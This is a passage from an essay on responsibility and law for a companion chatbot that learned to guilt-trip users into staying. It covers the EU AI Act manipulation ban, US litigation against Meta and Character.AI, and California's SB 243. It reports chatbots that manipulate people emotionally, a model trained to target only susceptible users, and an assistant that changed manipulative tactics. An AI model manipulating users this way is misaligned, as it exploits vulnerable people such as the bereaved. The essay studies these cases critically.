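From 1 May the company can no longer claim that it didn't know. Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk without a good enough reason. The company isn't reckless on the first morning, because retraining takes time, but it may be able to block the worst replies sooner. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. If nobody reads the employee's report for a month, the company has organised itself badly, which is another kind of negligence. If managers avoid the logs so that they won't learn of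 problems, they are like a smuggler who deliberately never opens the suitcase, and their ignorance doesn't excuse them.

By 1 July the company knows that the guilt trips are useful to it. If it keeps them for that reason, it now intends them. If it would keep them anyway because retraining is expensive, it is still only reckless. A landlord who finds that a broken boiler is driving out tenants on low rents, and leaves it broken for that reason, intends to drive them out even though he didn't break it.

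The dates also limit how large a gap in responsibility could be. Suppose the app sends 5,000 such replies every night until the company removes them on 1 October. It sends 305,000 before 1 May and 765,000 afterwards. Even if nobody is to blame for the earlier replies, the company knew about the problem when the app sent the later ones, which make up more than 70% of the total.

It also becomes easier to blame a particular person. In March, the relevant knowledge may be scattered among several people, but by July the head of the product has the facts and can order a change. What she decides in July doesn't make the company reckless in March, so a woman who used the app only in its first two months can at most accuse the company of negligence.

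### Novels, video games and chatbots

A company keeps control of its app after release, so it can learn from logs and change the app. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues base the company's responsibility on this ability. Their title refers to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. After the novel was published, there were reports of more suicides among young men.

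Voinea and colleagues think talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe, a concept they take from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Just as a child can use a cup as a stethoscope, an adult can treat generated text as the words of a boyfriend. This explains how people can feel so much for something they know isn't real. One woman compared her chatbot to romance novels, which people enjoy even though they know the stories aren't true.

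| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creator's control | Complete until publication, then very little | Sets the rules and can update them | Sets the starting personality and limits, and can change them at any time |
| The fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with every message |
| The audience's part | Interprets the story | Acts within the rules | Helps to write the story |
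| Stopping points | Ends of chapters and of the book | Levels or missions in many games | Few, since the chatbot is always available |

Voinea and colleagues argue that having less control over the story than a novelist doesn't make a chatbot's creators less responsible for its effects. They say people have a duty to take reasonable steps against harm that a prudent person could foresee. Goethe couldn't watch his readers or change the copies they had bought, but Riot Games can look for abusive behaviour among players of *League of Legends* and intervene automatically. A chatbot company can go further and monitor individual conversations as they happen. When Replika learned that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it updated them to reduce erotic role-play.

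Companies also design chatbots in ways that make it harder to tell fiction from reality. Users type into what looks like an ordinary messaging app, and the chatbot may write, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday." Werther contains no appeals to the reader to keep reading. A company that builds its product this way can foresee that some users will become too attached, even if it can't predict which ones.

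The argument works very well for the farewell case from 1 May onwards. It is less decisive about March, because a company's ability to monitor users shows what it could find out, not that it was careless. In their abstract, Voinea and colleagues hold companies responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, which sounds as if any harm would be enough. They are more careful in their conclusion, where responsibility depends on whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce risks it could manage. If grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts, they think withdrawing the chatbot may be right.

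Monitoring can intrude on users' privacy, since someone who confides in a companion app may not want the company to read the conversation. Software could count guilt-inducing goodbyes without any employee seeing them. But the company would have to know which users are bereaved to discover that its app treats them differently.

#### Models that nobody can recall

The argument assumes that the company runs the chatbot itself. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and alter it. Meta published the weights of the model that Williams and colleagues later trained on simulated users, and it could not monitor their copy or take it back.

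Such a developer is more like Goethe than like Riot Games. Goethe added lines to a later edition urging readers not to follow Werther's example. A developer can likewise publish a warning or a safer version, but the old copies stay in use.

If a second company turns the model into a companion app on its own servers, that company can monitor and withdraw the model, and it takes on the responsibility that comes with that control. But if the woman runs the model on her own laptop, nobody else can monitor or withdraw it, so control after release gives no basis for holding anyone but her responsible for what it then does.

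However, the developer still had control and knowledge before release. Because it can't fix its mistakes later, it has reason to test more thoroughly, just as engineers test a satellite more thoroughly than a bicycle. The duty of care therefore still applies, but earlier. It also has limits, since a developer can't foresee everything that strangers will train its model to do. Suppose a hobbyist retrains the model for longer conversations and publishes the result anonymously. He may well be to blame for the model's guilt trips, but nobody can find him, which is an epistemic gap rather than a responsibility gap of the original kind.

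### The user's share

The woman could have closed the app and knew it was software, so she seems to meet the control and knowledge conditions at least partly herself.

Some users do much more than others to shape how a chatbot treats them. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend and asked for him to be "dominant, possessive, and protective". If such a chatbot responds sulkily when she leaves, that is roughly what she asked for, whereas the woman in the farewell case made no such request.

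A user's partial responsibility doesn't automatically reduce the company's. If a man carelessly leaves his bicycle unlocked, whoever takes it is still fully responsible for the theft. The user's share matters more to what she can reasonably complain about. An adult who has switched on a clearly labelled "jealous partner" setting, and can easily switch it off, has a weak complaint if the AI acts jealous.

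Vulnerability cancels a user's share of the responsibility when it removes the knowledge or control that responsibility requires. A nine-year-old may not understand that nobody is waiting for her inside the phone. A man in acute grief may understand this and still be unable to put the phone down. Ordinary loneliness usually leaves a person some control, so it only reduces her share. Voinea and colleagues mention children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles as more likely to confuse the fiction with reality.

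This makes it a poor defence to say that most users can shrug off a guilt trip. In the experiment with simulated users, training taught the model to give harmful replies only to the few who were susceptible to them. A company that trains on feedback in this way may concentrate the harm on the people least responsible for it. The company also can't easily claim that it didn't know who was vulnerable. If its app records that a user's husband has just died and uses this to personalise her conversations, the company could use the same information to protect her.

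### Owing something without being at fault

Suppose the company tested its app carefully, missed the guilt trips through bad luck, and removed them as soon as it found them. It doesn't deserve blame, but it may still owe its users something.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel worse about it than a bystander would, and Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the driver also owes the child's parents an answer. The driver should explain what happened and assure them that he took care, and he may also need to apologise. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she met that obligation.

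Kiener adapts his argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who couldn't take his children to the beach today has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and now that he has hit a child, the next best thing includes answering to the parents. Telling them that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him would be disrespectful.

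David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Decency requires both the driver and the witnesses to be kind to the parents, so appealing to it wouldn't explain why the parents may demand an account from the driver in particular. Kiener's view does explain this, though he grants that he has no conclusive argument for it.

Many people usually work on an AI system, including engineers, testers and designers. If they all had a duty to guard against the harm and all helped cause it, they must all answer for it. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little, and that the difficulty is handling it in practice. A woman who has lost some sleep doesn't want a separate response from everyone involved. The company could appoint one person to answer for all of them, as long as that person can find out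 what happened.

#### Taking responsibility

David Enoch has argued that people sometimes become responsible for something by taking responsibility for it, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. Suppose a boy breaks a neighbour's window although his mother has supervised him properly. She isn't to blame, but she can take responsibility for the window, and she would be wrong to refuse. Enoch says events like this lie in the "penumbra" of a person's agency, close to her own actions but not among them.

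Kiener explored a similar idea in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asking whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act. For example, the head of the companion company might declare that she will answer for whatever the app does to its users. Companies often "take full responsibility" in a press release and then do nothing, so her declaration has to work like a promise that users can hold her to. But it can't make her guilty, just as a man who volunteers to be blamed for a crime he didn't commit still doesn't deserve the blame.

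Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that people who build AI systems should take responsibility for them because of what he calls moral entanglement. A citizen can feel obliged to make amends for what her country did before she was born, because belonging to that country is part of who she is. Goetze thinks computing professionals have a similar tie to the systems they design. An engineer who is proud of the companion's charm can't consistently say that its guilt trips have nothing to do with her. The tie is much weaker for a contractor who labelled data for a week, so entanglement doesn't reach everyone who helped cause the harm.

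#### What an answer can and can't give her

A sister who had made the woman feel guilty could explain herself, admit that she had been unfair and promise to stop.

A blameless company can do some of this, and even do it better than the sister. It may be able to show how training produced the guilt trips, while she might not understand her own motives. It can also test whether the guilt trips have stopped, which is more reliable than her promise.

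But it can't honestly admit to treating her unfairly, so she has nothing to forgive. Some people will feel this as a loss. Yet if nobody did wrong, she isn't owed a confession. It would be false, and a company that blamed a junior engineer in order to provide one would be wronging him.

She does have a claim to know whether the company is blameless. "We're sorry that this happened" is a fitting apology in March but an evasion in July, and she can't tell which it is unless she learns what the company knew and when. The company holds the test results, the logs and the minutes of the meeting. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Matthias, almost twenty years after his original paper, thought closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple. A duty to answer does little for users if the company can ignore their questions or choose which records to show them.

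## How does the law treat manipulation that nobody intended?

If the woman in the farewell case sued the company, she could choose a claim that doesn't depend on what anyone meant. Some claims do depend on this, such as fraud, which usually requires someone who knows that a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. But courts have long dealt with unintended harm, and three kinds of rule can apply to software that exploits people.

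| Kind of rule | What someone must prove | Main difficulty in the farewell case |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an effect | The system influenced people in a forbidden way, with a forbidden result | The result may be too small to count |
| Negligence | The company owed her care, took too little, and so harmed her | Showing what a careful company would have done |
| Liability for defective products | The product had a defect, and the defect harmed her | Deciding whether a sentence can be a defect |

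### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a ban on manipulation by AI systems. ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the wording of Article 5(1)(a), which applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
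4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban requires intent, but "effect" suggests that it doesn't. One way to reconcile them is to require that a company choose the technique on purpose, but not that it intend the full result. Suppose the designers of a betting app add a fake countdown clock to sell a few more bets, and some players lose their rent money. On this reading, the ban would cover the app even though the designers didn't mean to ruin anyone. It wouldn't cover the companion app, because nobody chose to use guilt.

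The European Commission reads the article more broadly in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines define purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's free choices or that "objectively aim" to do so. They state that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn manipulation from examples in its training data or because manipulating people earns it better feedback. The guidelines cite the paper by Carroll and colleagues for the first possibility. The objective can also be the system's own, since the Act's definition of an AI system allows for objectives that nobody explicitly programmed.

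This reading fits the farewell case well, but it gives the word "purposefully" little effect. It is also in tension with the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still prefer the narrower reading.

#### Incidental manipulation

The guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. They don't define "incidental". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which commented on an earlier draft of the law, suggested distinguishing a systematic pattern of manipulation toward some outcome from random chance. By this test, one guilt trip in ten thousand replies would be incidental, but guilt trips in 40% of replies to goodbyes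 would not.

Franklin and his colleagues would also ask how unaware people are of the influence, though they admit that this test can miss open guilt trips. The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem because they also cover influence that people notice but can't control or resist.

#### How much harm is enough?

Twenty minutes of lost sleep isn't significant harm. But under the guidelines, authorities should consider how effects build up, how many people they reach and how vulnerable those people are. Short-term effects may count for less "unless they occur frequently". Losing sleep every night for a year might count as significant harm, especially if it made the woman ill.

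Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The ban can cover an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, leading to addiction-like behaviour and potentially to suicidal behaviour. It doesn't cover an app that gets people to use it more by imitating human emotion but isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The app in the farewell case falls somewhere between these two examples.

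Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could worsen someone's mental state over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers harm that accumulates, as Krook accepts, but such harm is likely to be hard to prove. An authority would need to connect a gradual decline to hundreds of ordinary-looking chats while the person's job, health and friendships were changing too.

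The neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b) concerns systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. But the guidelines exclude loneliness, because anyone may experience it, so of the two bans, only Article 5(1)(a) could apply to an app that exploits adults' loneliness.

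An authority normally asks how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. That test could miss a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which targeted only a few susceptible users. The Commission therefore lets authorities consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

#### A question about care returns

The Commission also asks whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. For example, a well-being chatbot might push some users into extreme exercise without rest or water. If that could foreseeably lead to heart attacks and the company had taken no suitable precautions, the ban would apply even though the company wanted its users to be healthy. But a company that tested its companion chatbot carefully and still missed the guilt trips aimed at bereaved users might escape the ban.

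National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. The ban has applied since February 2025 and the fines since August 2025. As of October 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under the ban.

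European consumer law may be more useful against small harms. It forbids unfair practices likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision she wouldn't otherwise take, and it doesn't require the harm to be significant. The Commission's guidance on that law treats continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as such a decision. A plea that keeps people in an app for twenty minutes could therefore break consumer law even if the harm is far too small for the AI Act's ban to apply.

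### The Los Angeles verdict

The most important US finding so far concerns social media feeds rather than chatbots. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman the court identified as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages (AP, 2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

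Section 230, a federal law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on features the companies had built themselves, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. During the five-week trial, the companies repeatedly objected that the questions were moving into content.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, she wrote that jurors had been told throughout not to base their decision on content, and that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independently of content.

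The jury found negligence, so it didn't have to decide that anyone wanted to make Kaley ill. Her lawyers had to show that the platforms were a substantial factor in her illness, but not that they were the only cause. In the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That may well be true of teenagers in general, but it doesn't rule out the platforms being one of several causes of Kaley's illness.

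Punitive damages require more than negligence. In California a jury may award them only for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. That kind of malice is closer to recklessness than to intent to harm.

The verdict doesn't settle what would happen in the farewell case. Engineers knew they were building autoplay, but nobody at the companion company knew they were building an app that pleads. The woman's lawyers would have to argue that the company was careless because it rewarded long conversations without checking how the model prolonged them.

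Both companies filed notices of appeal in July 2026. The outcome matters to many other people. Legal Reader counts more than 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case that state prosecutors brought, and Meta said it would appeal.

### When the product talks

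A companion app's plea comes from the company's own model rather than from another user, so Section 230 may give chatbot companies less protection than it gives social networks. But they can argue instead that a chatbot's replies are speech protected by the First Amendment, and that words can't be a defective product.

Both arguments came up after Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to make children dependent on them, that the chatbots had drawn her son into sexual conversations, and that one had urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died.

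In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the claims of negligence and product liability. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but this shows little about intention because the claim also requires outrageous conduct.

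In a ruling of this kind, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death.

Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, accusing it of preying on children and breaking the state's consumer protection law. The unredacted complaint became public in October 2026. No court has yet tested the accusations.

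#### Can a sentence be a defect?

Judge Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is part of the app, but harder to apply to a guilt trip. In 1991 an American appeals court considered a suit against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two readers who had needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms. They alleged that errors in the book had misled them. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, so the readers couldn't use product liability law against the publisher. But it distinguished the book from pilots' navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because people use them more like instruments.

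The woman could avoid the problem by basing her claim on how the model was trained rather than on the sentence it wrote. The company's choice to reward long conversations was a design decision, whatever the model later wrote. Many American courts also ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. Flourish would help her show that one was, though the company could answer that Flourish is a different kind of app.

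The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier for products sold after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. But the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so the woman would need a diagnosis, and tiredness in the mornings would not be enough. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

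### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers can also write rules for chatbots, so that each user doesn't have to prove what a careful company would have done. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is software. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must include referring users at risk to crisis services.

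An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against certain sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

None of these duties depends on an intention to manipulate. An operator that omits the reminders breaks the law whether it forgot them or withheld them on purpose. An operator's knowledge matters only for some duties, such as those toward minors.

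But SB 243 doesn't forbid guilt trips. An earlier draft would have restricted features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this. The woman in the farewell case is an adult who knows she is talking to software, so the company could comply fully and its chatbot could still keep her awake. Krook's doubts about transparency apply here too. He argues that people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is, and cites growing evidence that labels can *increase* their trust in it.

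### Would rules about effects ban ordinary persuasion?

California's legislators may have had a good reason to be cautious. A law against every influence that changes what people do would forbid charity appeals, election posters and parents' advice to their children. Even a law limited to influence that leads people to do something they later regret would cover a friend who sincerely recommends a film that turns out to be bad.

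The AI Act's ban applies only when there is both a certain kind of technique and significant harm. The Commission also exempts lawful persuasion, which it says may appeal to emotions as well as reason. But it describes persuasion as also explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works. Hardly any advertisement does this, yet the Commission accepts that ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Its account of persuasion is therefore better understood as advice on staying safely within the law than as a description of everything the law allows.

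The harm requirement leaves much of what philosophers would call manipulation outside the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban's underlying goal is to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Yet the Commission lists a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking as an example of a permitted system, because the benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Irving could defend manipulating Tonya for her own good in the same way. The ban therefore protects autonomy only where losing it is likely to cause serious harm.

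#### Sunstein's right

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated. In *Manipulation as Theft*, he argues that some manipulators are like thieves, and that the law should forbid theft whether it happens by force, by lies or by manipulation. On this view, a company that tricks someone into an unwanted subscription has taken her money even if everything it told her was true.

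Sunstein is more cautious about a general *legal* right. A law against manipulation as such could be too vague for people to know what it forbids, and broad enough to cover harmless behaviour. The law doesn't punish most lies, or even most cruelty. He recommends starting with bans on particular practices. For example, a rule that gyms must let members cancel as easily as they joined doesn't restrict advertising or require anyone to define manipulation.

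This approach works well for practices that lawmakers already know about. It works less well for software that learns, because if pleading is banned, a model might start hinting at a secret instead, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant changed tactics. A general ban like the AI Act's can cover tactics that nobody has thought of, but it has the vagueness that worries Sunstein.

The comparison with theft also fits the farewell case imperfectly. Someone who leaves a restaurant with another person's coat, mistaking it for his own, isn't a thief. But the owner can still demand the coat back, and if the person who took it has sold it, a court can make him pay the owner for it. If taking twenty minutes of the woman's evening resembles taking her property, the company might owe her something even though it didn't commit theft.

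### Being liable without having done wrong

In 1944 the California Supreme Court heard the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in it. The court decided the case on negligence, but Justice Roger Traynor argued that the company should pay even if it had been careful. He reasoned that the company was better able than Escola to prevent such accidents and could spread the cost among its customers, whereas the injury could overwhelm her. The court adopted this kind of liability for defective products in 1963.

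Traynor's argument is about who should bear a cost. If the companion company had to pay on this basis, the judgment would only treat harm from guilt trips as an expense of selling companions. It wouldn't show that anyone at the company had treated the woman badly.

A finding of negligence comes much closer to a finding of wrongdoing, because it means the company took less care than it should have. Even so, a court can find people negligent even if they did their best. In an English case of 1837, a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had honestly used his own judgement, but the court held him to the judgement of a prudent person. This problem matters less for a company that can hire experts than for a farmer who may just have been foolish.

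A company that escapes liability may still have behaved badly. Managers who knowingly keep an AI system's guilt trips because they work treat every user with contempt, including those harmed too slightly to sue. A settlement doesn't establish whether a company was liable, since companies may settle to avoid publicity or the cost of a trial.

The law can change what people owe each other. Before there were rules of the road, nobody wronged other travellers merely by keeping to the right, but driving on the right is now reckless in a country that drives on the left. Similarly, morality alone doesn't require a company to have its chatbot remind a teenager to take a break after exactly three hours. Once the law sets that interval and parents rely on it, a company that ignores the rule fails them, even if it means no harm.
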